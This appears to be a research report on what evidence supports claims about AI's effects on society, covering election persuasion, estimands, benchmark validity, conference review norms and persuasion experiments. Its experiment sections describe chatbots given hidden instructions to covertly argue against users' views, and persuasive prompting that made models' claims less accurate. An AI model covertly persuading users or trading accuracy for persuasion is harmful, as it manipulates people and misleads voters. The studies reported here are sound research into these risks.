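# Standards of evidence for claims about AI's effects on society

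## What a claim about AI's effect on society asserts

Standards of evidence are the rules by which a group of people decides when to accept a claim, publish it or act on it. Medicine has long had written standards, but there is no common set for claims about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. People often claim, for example, that chatbots sway elections, automation destroys jobs, AI companions harm mental health, or AI models help attackers. Researchers from different fields can read the same study of chatbots and voters and disagree about whether it shows anything about elections.

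A societal-effect claim states that an AI system changes something about a population or an institution, beyond what the system outputs. "Chatbots change election results" is a societal-effect claim, and its truth depends on much more than a claim about output, such as "This model writes fluent campaign leaflets."

### From a chatbot's text to an election result

For chatbots to change an election result, they must be able to write persuasive text, voters must see it, and some voters must change their minds because of it. Those changes must last until the vote and must not cancel out across the electorate. The net effect must also exceed what would have happened without chatbots. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a proposal to model such pathways from capabilities to outcomes for AI in general, and to mark the points where a small change in circumstances makes a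 large difference.

Researchers can study the text without involving voters by sending the chatbot prompts and scoring the replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, used more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections to see whether its models ran a web search when a user asked about candidates, polling or election dates. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recorded whether a model would agree to argue a political case when told to. In their first experiment, all four models always did.

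Surveys and usage logs provide evidence about how often voters encounter such text. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Politics makes up a small part of that use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. The share of voters who have at least one such conversation over a whole campaign could be much larger. A campaign could also try to buy exposure. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large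 Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. The advertising reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages.

Researchers usually test whether text changes people's minds with a randomized controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns people or groups by chance to a treatment or a comparison condition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, but the participants had all agreed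 in advance to have a conversation.

Showing that a change in opinion lasts requires a second survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues surveyed their participants again five weeks later, and a little over half of the original shift remained among those who answered. But a changed answer about college tuition for immigrants doesn't establish that a person's vote changed. Because ballots are secret, researchers can't use official records to see which candidate someone chose after talking to a chatbot, so they have to rely on what people report or on vote totals for whole districts.

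A claim about society also requires that the individual changes add up to a net change. Suppose chatbots persuade 2% of voters to switch from party A to party B, and another 2% to switch from B to A. Experiments on individuals would detect persuasion, but the election result would not change. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rival campaigns often compete for the same audiences. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whatever view each participant already held, so persuading a supporter lowered support for the policy and persuading an opponent raised it. An average effect "in the assigned direction" therefore does not measure the change in total support.

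An experiment will also understate the effect if a persuaded voter persuades her husband and he happens to be in the comparison group. This is called interference. It occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which the usual interpretation of an RCT assumes doesn't happen. A local intervention changes one person's exposure while everyone else's stays the same, whereas a global intervention changes the exposure of a whole population, as in an election in which half the country uses chatbots. Evidence about global interventions has to come from comparisons between whole towns or countries, or from simulations.

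What would have happened without AI is the hardest part to observe, since nobody can rerun an election without chatbots. Other influences would still have shaped the vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, note that online campaign advertising on Google and Meta alone cost $1.35 billion in the 2024 US presidential race, and that party loyalty, which people often form early in life, filters most of what voters hear. Whether AI changed the winner also depends on the margin, because a net shift of one percentage point can change the result of a race decided by half a point but not one decided by eight points.

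Researchers can chain some of these steps together with arithmetic. Chen and colleagues asked what would happen if a campaign showed their Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults. About 0.88% of the people who saw it had gone on to a real conversation, and their experiments suggested a lasting shift of about 5 percentage points among people who talked to the chatbot:

130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes.

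The estimate accounts for exposure, persuasion and how much the effect fades over a month. It is based on the assumption that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. The researchers had reason to doubt this after comparing the transcripts. The estimate also leaves out advertising by the other party. If that party bought the same advertisements with the same success, the net effect would fall to about zero.

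Most studies cover one link of this chain, which explains much of the disagreement about AI and elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts strong laboratory results with a lack of evidence for persuasion outside the laboratory, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes the ability to persuade from actual influence. The laboratory results and the doubts about elections can both be right because they concern different links. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), on AI projects for social good, gives authors a similar rule. Results on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can support a claim about task performance, but a claim of real-world benefit needs studies of users or of systems in use.

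### Estimands, counterfactuals and marginal risk

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argue in *What is Your Estimand?* that researchers should be able to state the estimand of any quantitative study. The estimand is the exact quantity the study tries to estimate, including who is affected, by what, compared with what, and for how long. Stating it matters because a single question can refer to many different quantities.

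Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American registered voters a chatbot to use in daily life and produced three estimates of how much it persuades. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. Being given that version had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that compares a shift in people's answers with their normal spread. This average includes the 40% who never encountered a mention of basic income. Among people who encountered the argument because they were given that version, the estimate was 0.068. A third group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which had an effect of 0.36. These estimates don't contradict each other because each has a different estimand (the effect being estimated).

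Every estimand contains a comparison, and in a claim about AI the comparison is with a counterfactual: what would have happened without the AI system. The choice of counterfactual can decide the answer. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points over an unrelated video. A video of a teacher arguing the same case raised it by about as much. Against silence the chatbot added 13 points, and against the teacher it added roughly nothing. (Newer models have since pulled ahead of campaign advertisements, as Chen, Kalla and Le found.)

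The second comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, allow. Researchers concerned about attackers often measure it with an uplift study, an experiment on how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. They might give one group of novices a chatbot and a search engine and another group only the search engine, then compare how far each gets in a mock break-in to a computer network. People disagree about how much weight marginal risk should carry in a decision.

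An experiment of this kind is often impossible. Researchers cannot, for example, randomly choose which of a country's accountants live in a world with AI. Economists then use observational studies, which rely on variation the researchers did not create, such as the difference in hiring between occupations that use AI heavily and those that barely use it.

### Validity, and two ways to be wrong

Three kinds of validity describe how far a result supports a conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts them to AI from older work on experiments in the social sciences.

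Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues report that OpenAI rated the political persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly from people's impressions of how persuasive its messages were. They add that such impressions rarely track whether a message changes anybody's mind. A high score on such a test might reflect polished prose rather than an ability to change minds.

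A study has internal validity if its own comparison supports its causal conclusion. A survey might find that chatbot users switch parties more often than other people, but chatbot users may be younger, and younger voters may switch more often with or without a chatbot. Random assignment deals with that problem, though a randomized trial can still produce a misleading comparison, for instance when members of the comparison group use a chatbot at home without telling the researchers.

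External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings, systems and times. The result of a December 2024 experiment with paid American volunteers and one version of Claude may be correct for those volunteers but may not hold for Polish pensioners or for models released two years later.

Even a careful reader of a sound study can raise a false alarm, by concluding that AI causes a harm when it does not, or miss a harm that is real. Velez and colleagues treated their participants' answers as votes in a hypothetical ballot on basic income and estimated that the hidden instruction moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. An official who takes this as proof that chatbots swing ballots risks a false alarm, while taking it as proof of no effect risks a missed harm, because a two-point shift is well inside the interval and would decide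 a close race.

The evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence the official should require before taking a given action. Many scientists by custom accept a result when its p-value, the chance of a result at least that large if there were no effect, is below 0.05. The guidelines for AI trials set a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. The eight-week effect of 0.034 has a one-sided p-value of 0.025, so it meets the customary threshold but not the stricter one. With the same data, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms.

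### Three communities

Machine-learning researchers publish new models, methods and the benchmarks that rank them mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Other researchers in the field review the papers, often while their own submissions are under review in the same round, and decisions come within a few months on a fixed yearly calendar. Authors may also have to fill in a checklist that includes a question about positive and negative societal impacts. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents gather and use causal evidence, names the risk that readers might take scores on synthetic tasks as a sign that an agent is ready to deploy. Companies also publish results outside this system. When they release a model, they often issue a model card or system card with evaluation results, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes, and no referee has to approve it first.

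Computational social scientists come from political science, sociology, economics, psychology and computer science, and use large digital datasets and online experiments to study human behaviour and estimate effects on people. University ethics boards review their plans, many researchers publicly register their analysis before they see the data, and journal referees judge the finished paper. This takes time. Velez and colleagues were fast, enrolling their first participants in June 2026 and having a manuscript by late November. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues ran in December 2024, the manuscript followed in May 2025, and the journal version appeared in 2026. AI companies release new models before journals publish studies of the current ones. Chen, Kalla and Le launched an experiment in August and ran a second in November 2025 because a new wave of models had come out soon after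 the first began.

Policy work is the loosest of the three groupings. Agencies write rules and guidance, legislatures pass statutes, expert panels write reports, and courts decide whether a particular defendant is liable for a particular injury. Agencies answer to courts and ministers, legislators to voters, panels to governments and fellow experts, and trial judges to appeal courts. A legislature can act within weeks of a scandal or delay a bill for years, while a court has to wait for a case and then judges past events. Expert panels often rely on evidence synthesis, a structured review that weighs many studies and grades confidence in the conclusion. The best-known panel on AI produced the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. It had almost 100 experts, and its nomination process involved 30 countries.

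Norms of evidence also differ between areas of policy. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher on AI policy, contrasts health policy, which relies on randomized trials and observational data, with economic policy, which also accepts theory and forecasts. A finance ministry could therefore accept a macroeconomic projection of job losses from AI as evidence, while a health ministry might ask for a trial.

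This report covers the kinds of evidence roughly in order from a system's output to its outcomes in society. Benchmarks come first because they measure only what a system produces. Experiments with recruited participants come next, then platform experiments and company data on ordinary use, then employment records and surveys of whole populations. Simulations follow, since researchers use them where they cannot experiment on a society. Next are case reports and court findings, which start with a harm that has already happened and work back to the system. Expert reviews, forecasts and official standards come last because they draw on all the other kinds.

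## Benchmarks and what machine-learning venues accept

Machine-learning researchers usually support a claim about a system with its score on a benchmark, often the share of its replies that pass. The test involves no members of the public and has no effect outside the computer. People can still treat the score as evidence about society, because those who never see the prompts take the benchmark's name as a description of the model.

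*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. An automated classifier called Perspective API rates how toxic each completion is. Researchers came to treat this pairing as the standard measure of toxicity despite the classifier's biases, and it is now part of larger test suites for "responsible AI". Journalists, regulators and companies choosing a model rely on benchmark results. A company might take a low toxicity score to mean that its customers will see less abuse. That conclusion needs evidence, which the score doesn't provide, that the classifier agrees with people about what is abusive, that the sentence openings resemble what customers type, and that customers saw more abuse with whatever the company used before.

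A safety score also leaves out how many people a failure would reach. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them mainly or only report a pass/fail rate. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

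They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their printed results for violence and sexual content do not match their own formula, so the last column here shows results recalculated with that formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Such requests per million queries | Answered requests per million queries |
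|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 9,010 |

The model refuses violent requests least often, but estimated exposure to sexual content is about six times larger than exposure to violence. Exposure to self-harm content is lowest, but one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many explicit stories, and the formula ignores severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The estimate also assumes that the model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and it counts answers rather than injuries.

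### The review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark papers establish construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (2018 to 2024), and the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (2020 to 2024). They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that were off-topic, had no empirical test or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those by hand and kept 445.

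One expert read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about how its authors defined the phenomenon, chose the tasks, scored the replies and defended their claims. A second expert did the same for 46 papers. Agreement between the two reviews was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore reliable enough to show large patterns but not differences of a few points.

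The reviewers found a definition of the phenomenon in 78.2% of the papers but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so roughly three papers in five gave either no definition or a contested one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English question, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. All the test items came from easily available data in 12.3% of the papers, and some did in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers can't tell whether a two-point lead is real. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

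The most relevant figure for claims about society is that 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Data chosen for convenience can have flaws that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

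They also judged GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics. Models did noticeably worse on new, similar problems, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into training data. Citing GSM8K as evidence of "logical reasoning" is a larger problem, because the questions also test reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

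The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, a gap that matters for public claims. Reviewers in some neighbouring fields already have instructions on benchmark validity. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tell them to expect a discussion of each benchmark's construct validity, and warn that wide use of a benchmark does not make it valid.

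### A bias benchmark, step by step

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't show who is strong. BBQ yields an accuracy score and a separate bias score, and AI companies mostly report the accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

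The benchmark is meant to measure a tendency to rely on stereotypes about groups of people. A model that answers "John" may have relied on a stereotype, or it may have failed to recognize that the passage gives no answer. Both mistakes lower the accuracy score equally, so a developer could raise the score by improving the model's reading comprehension without changing how it treats men and women.

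Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy measures bias by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they could use. If it does, models' rankings on BBQ should correlate more with their rankings on other bias benchmarks than with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks. Instead, the average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Not every benchmark fails this test, since OR-Bench, which measures excessive refusals, passed it comfortably.

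A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, may give worse fairness scores to models that know more about actual inequality. The model has to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 from a list of attributes that includes race and gender, and it scores badly if its guesses differ between groups, even though real incomes do differ. Desai and colleagues found that the scores tracked knowledge more closely than they tracked other measures of bias.

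These results don't prove that BBQ accuracy is worthless. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so a weak correlation with BBQ could mean that the other benchmarks are flawed, or that "bias" covers several unrelated things. Models' rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to their rankings on its race questions than to their rankings on other benchmarks' gender questions, which suggests that test design strongly influences the rankings. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which makes strong models do well on almost every test. Still, their result weakens the common inference that a new model with higher BBQ accuracy is less biased.

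A claim about an effect on society needs even more evidence. Suppose a company says its model will make hiring fairer. Even a perfect bias score would only measure how the model answers short questions about people at the gym. The company would also have to show that the result carries over to job applications, that recruiters act on the model's advice, and that they treat applicants more equally than they did without it.

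### Social claims and the reviewers who pass them

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that machine-learning papers routinely make "social claims", meaning statements about a new method's social benefits or practical abilities, and usually support them only with numbers such as benchmark accuracy. This category is broader than claims about societal effects because it includes promises that a system will simply work. Examples include a 2014 paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance" and a 2018 paper that called it convenient for many kinds of identification. US police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a face-recognition error.

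Williams's arrest shows that face recognition can fail badly in use, but it doesn't show that the wording of research papers contributed. Kou and colleagues leave tracing links between claims and harms to later work, and they don't count how many papers overclaim. Their main contribution is to explain why reviewers so rarely object.

Machine-learning venues accept unsupported claims about effects on society partly because experienced readers don't take them seriously. These readers know that many methods fail outside the laboratory, so they discount a line about transforming medicine and don't ask for proof. Journalists and officials who read the same paper may not know to discount it. Reviewers also lack a standard to apply. They know that a performance claim needs evidence such as a comparison with the best existing method, but the field has few agreed examples of what would support a claim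 about patients or schools. Many reviewers also think that judging these claims is not their job, because they see machine-learning researchers as responsible for building general models and other people as responsible for what happens next.

Kou and colleagues add an account of incentives, which they call "computational capture". The standard route to publication is a public dataset, a shared task and a shared scoring rule, and researchers who leave it take a risk. They cite a group of computer-networking researchers who tried to present their work differently, had papers rejected several times as irrelevant or trivial, and ended up compromising. Universities and funders reward apparent social impact, so authors have a reason to mention it but not to measure it. Later authors can then cite the earlier promises as if they were established.

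Some venues ask for more than benchmark results. The Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference (IAAI) has sought "deployed applications with measurable benefits" for more than three decades, and Kou and colleagues say that its papers typically offer more varied evidence. They find that papers in the application tracks at NeurIPS, ICML and similar conferences still tend to rely on benchmarks alone. IAAI's record shows that reviewers within the discipline can demand evidence from use, so its absence elsewhere is a matter of convention rather than a technical limit. IAAI's rule wouldn't suit every venue, because it selects for finished systems and a new training algorithm has no deployment to report. Other venues could instead require that authors without evidence from use not claim benefits in use.

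Defenders of basic research reply that scientists can't foresee who will use their results, and that holding them responsible for later uses would discourage free inquiry. Kou and colleagues respond that outside pressure has sometimes improved science. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that enrolled only very similar patients, and researchers developed a more practical kind of trial alongside the traditional one. Kou and colleagues also say that much "basic" research already serves its funders' purposes, citing US Department of Defense grants.

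The AIDS case shows that social pressure can help research, but not that it usually does, and the point about funding doesn't help a reviewer judge a particular manuscript. A narrower answer seems stronger. Researchers can be responsible for what they write without being responsible for every later use of their methods. A researcher who writes that a method will improve cancer screening can defend the sentence, narrow it or delete it, and remains free to study whatever she likes. Kou and colleagues want to go further, because they think even theoretical papers make implicit social claims that authors should spell out. That is much harder to enforce, since a reviewer would have to guess what readers might infer. Their practical suggestions are more modest. They propose a catalogue of common social claims with the evidence that usually supports each, and diagrams in papers that link each claim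 to its evidence.

### Papers that report a deployment

Even research intended to benefit society is seldom tested in use. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* surveys 112 papers on AI agents for social good, of which 28 reported any deployment or small-scale test. The true number could be somewhat higher, because two language models did much of the coding from titles and abstracts, and they agreed only moderately with a human coder about deployment. Under the survey's rule that evaluation should match the strength of a social claim, papers without such a test could not claim benefits in use.

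*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) examines the special tracks for socially useful AI at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Their criteria most clearly reward projects that invent a new method and deploy it, or come close to deploying it. Wilder and Zhou see two bad effects. Researchers steer partner charities and agencies towards problems that call for a novel algorithm, even when an ordinary one would meet their needs. They also treat the launch as the end of the project and do little to examine whether it helped anyone.

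One proposed remedy is to borrow standards from medicine and economics. Researchers who run a pilot, a small first trial, should claim only what a pilot can show, such as whether staff could use the system and what went wrong. A claim about impact typically needs a randomized controlled trial (RCT) or a careful non-randomized comparison. Researchers who run an RCT should preregister their sample size, outcomes and analysis, so that they can't search the results afterwards for something that looks like an effect. They should also calculate beforehand the smallest effect the trial could detect.

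Researchers also need to justify their choice of outcome. A health-messaging project may record how often people open its messages because the platform logs this automatically, but people can open messages without getting healthier. Choosing the unit of randomization can also be difficult. If a hospital's whole staff sees an algorithm's advice, researchers can't withhold it from half the patients and would have to randomize hospitals. Algorithms that ration something, such as calls from a nurse, are even harder to evaluate. Comparing patients who got a call with those who didn't would estimate the value of the call. The value of the algorithm is the difference in outcomes between letting it choose whom to call and letting staff choose.

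Where randomization is impossible, project teams often compare outcomes before and after a system's launch. Wilder and Zhou treat this as a type of observational study and ask for at least a look at the earlier trend. For example, a food charity might complete 70% of its deliveries when it introduces a scheduling system and 78% six months later. If the rate had already been rising by two points a month, the old trend would have reached 82%, so the system may have lowered the rate by four points rather than raised it by eight. Extending the earlier trend in this way is called an interrupted time series. It assumes that the trend would have continued, which may not hold for a delivery rate near its ceiling, but it at least makes the counterfactual explicit.

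When Wilder and Zhou were writing, AI conferences did not require preregistration, and the NeurIPS author checklist did not mention it. They proposed that authors should declare whether they preregistered a field experiment, and that reviewers should be more sceptical if they did not.

### What the conferences have asked for

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, covering items such as whether authors share code and data. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement about ethical and social consequences. Within a few years it had moved most of this into a general paper checklist, and NeurIPS (2025) told authors they did not need a section titled "broader impacts".

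Kou and colleagues describe impact statements and ethics checklists as shallow and loosely enforced. These tools were also aimed at harm that research might do. In 2023 NeurIPS flagged 3.77% of submissions for ethics review, under headings such as bias, privacy violations and research integrity. An unsupported promise of benefit doesn't obviously fall under any of these headings.

The closest thing to a rule about overclaiming is the first item in NeurIPS's *paper information checklist*, under which the main claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results, including in how far the results are likely to generalize. A reviewer who applied this strictly would have to object to an abstract that promises better medical care because of a benchmark result. But according to Kou and colleagues, reviewers tend not to regard such a promise as one of the paper's claims.

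The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines give real-world work a clearer place by letting authors label a submission "Use-Inspired" if its main contribution is designing an approach for a specific application. The label concerns whether a method suits a need, and a paper could qualify without measuring any effect on users. The NeurIPS (2026) track for evaluations and datasets has separate reviewing advice for each, which at least gives reviewers a place to ask what a test measures.

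Position papers, which argue for a view about what the field or society should do, follow different rules. ICML opened a track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) presented the NeurIPS track as a way for researchers to discuss how their methods affect the wider world. Under the NeurIPS (2026) call for position papers, the track allows a wider range of methods than other tracks and has different standards for significance. For 2026 the organizers also put more weight on the quality of argument, and the titles they offered as inspiration included "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society".

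That sample title is a strong claim about AI's effect on society. A position paper can make a good case for it from other people's evidence, and conferences need a place for such arguments. But acceptance means that reviewers found the argument novel, rigorous and significant, not that anyone estimated the effect. A journalist or legislator who sees only "published at NeurIPS" could miss the difference.

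*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the wording of a claim to the evidence that reviewers can inspect. It addresses claims that a very capable model is safe enough to release, and argues that evidence gets thinner as the stakes rise. An ordinary image-recognition paper normally comes with code and a test set, while a company that reports "no uplift above threshold" for weapons almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason for the threshold.

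Under their scheme, authors would list each safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the materials someone would need to check it. This would apply when they use a result to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that its developer may deploy it, but not when they only report a capability score, such as a result on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Authors would normally publish the materials. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the materials to a confidential panel, and readers would treat the claim as strong but qualified. If even a panel couldn't see them, the authors could mention the result as background but could not base a conclusion about safety on it.

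The last provision is the most useful, because it lets companies keep secrets but requires them to make weaker claims when they do. A NeurIPS rule would not cover system cards, however, where companies make many of their safety claims. Reproducibility also doesn't ensure that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Anyone can rerun BBQ and get the same accuracy, but that accuracy is still a doubtful measure of bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends the further precaution of reporting capability, resistance to misuse and openness about methods separately instead of merging them into a single safety score.

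### Whether ethics and safety researchers disagree about evidence

The proposals above come from both AI ethics researchers, who mostly study discrimination and other present harms, and AI safety researchers, who mostly study dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The two groups disagree often enough that one might expect their standards of evidence to differ.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers from the conferences FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the scores by hand. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field. A second language model read the remaining 163 in full and sorted their contents into 15 themes.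 The most common theme, "Safety claims must earn evidential authority", appeared in 74.65% of these ethics papers and 76.09% of these safety papers.

Those percentages cover only the 163 papers that already engage with the other side, not each field as a whole. They represent 53 of 71 ethics papers and 70 of 92 safety papers. The theme's label also overstates what the count measures. A paper is included if it contains at least one of the theme's topics, and the most common topic is safety evaluation and benchmarking. Some papers may therefore be included because they discuss safety tests, not because they demand better ones. No human coder checked the themes independently.

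The individual papers are more persuasive than the percentages. Many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure, according to one ethics paper, and according to another, a test of a model's behaviour can't measure the model's effect on its users. A safety paper found a similar problem with probes, which are tools that look for signs of truthfulness inside a model. The probes might instead be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation.

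## Laboratory and online experiments with people

Benchmarks evaluate only a model's output. To learn how that output affects people, researchers have to compare people who use the system with similar people who don't. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to these groups at random. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics, skill and anything else that matters, including things nobody thought to measure. A clear difference in their outcomes is then evidence that the system caused it.

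The result still depends on choices the researchers make beforehand about who takes part, what the comparison group does instead, what counts as the outcome and when to measure it. They usually subtract the comparison group's average from the AI group's and report the difference with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval is wide, the size of the effect remains largely uncertain.

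Much of the evidence behind warnings about AI and elections comes from persuasion experiments, while warnings about attackers draw on uplift studies.

### Persuasion experiments with 76,977 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. As in the team's 2026 experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 at the start and end. In between, the treatment group chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a fixed side on one of 707 policy questions. Participants had to stay for at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten, with an average of seven exchanges over nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive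 conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists the result of Hackenburg and colleagues' study as 12 percentage points. That is close to the figure for the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.76 points. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points, which is the better figure for a typical chatbot in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the best combination of model, instructions and extra training at 15.9 points, which is more relevant to concerns about a well-equipped campaign.

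A 12-point effect means that the average rating rose by 12 on the 100-point scale, for example from 50 to 62, not that 12% of people changed sides.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

The researchers also tested whether models trained with more computing power are more persuasive. Across all models, ten times as much computing power was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The relationship was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation using the same method, but weak and uncertain among models that companies had finished training by their own methods (0.32 points, −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equal in size differed by 3.5 points, more than the study's estimate for a hundredfold increase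 in computing power. A forecast based only on computing power would therefore miss the larger influence, which is how companies train a model after its initial training.

The most effective instruction, to give the participant plenty of facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the strongest models less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. An election study that recorded only vote shares would not detect any effect of the inaccurate claims on voters' factual beliefs.

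### Comparisons with human persuaders

The control group in those experiments met no persuader, but voters in a real campaign meet many. Bengio and colleagues list three experiments that included a human baseline. Real covert propaganda moved readers by 23 points and AI-written propaganda by 21.2. On policy questions, short AI-written texts moved readers by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. In a trivia quiz where people talked with their persuader, the AI changed beliefs by 17 points and humans by 9. AI roughly matched people in written persuasion and did much better in conversation, though the quiz asked simple questions on which few people have strong beliefs.

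The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with much stronger human persuaders than earlier experiments had, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary Prolific workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 to 8.2 points more than these groups did. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, against 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

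To try to close the gap, the researchers let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. This suggests that the advantage comes from the volume of argument, and it may shrink wherever people won't read long replies.

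Most persuasion experiments record what people say they think, so participants may be telling the researchers what they seem to want to hear. The 2026 team addressed this in two ways, one of which was to give each person a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by 7 pence. A donation is harder to fake than a rating, although £1 is a small sum and giving to a popular charity is easier than abandoning a political party.

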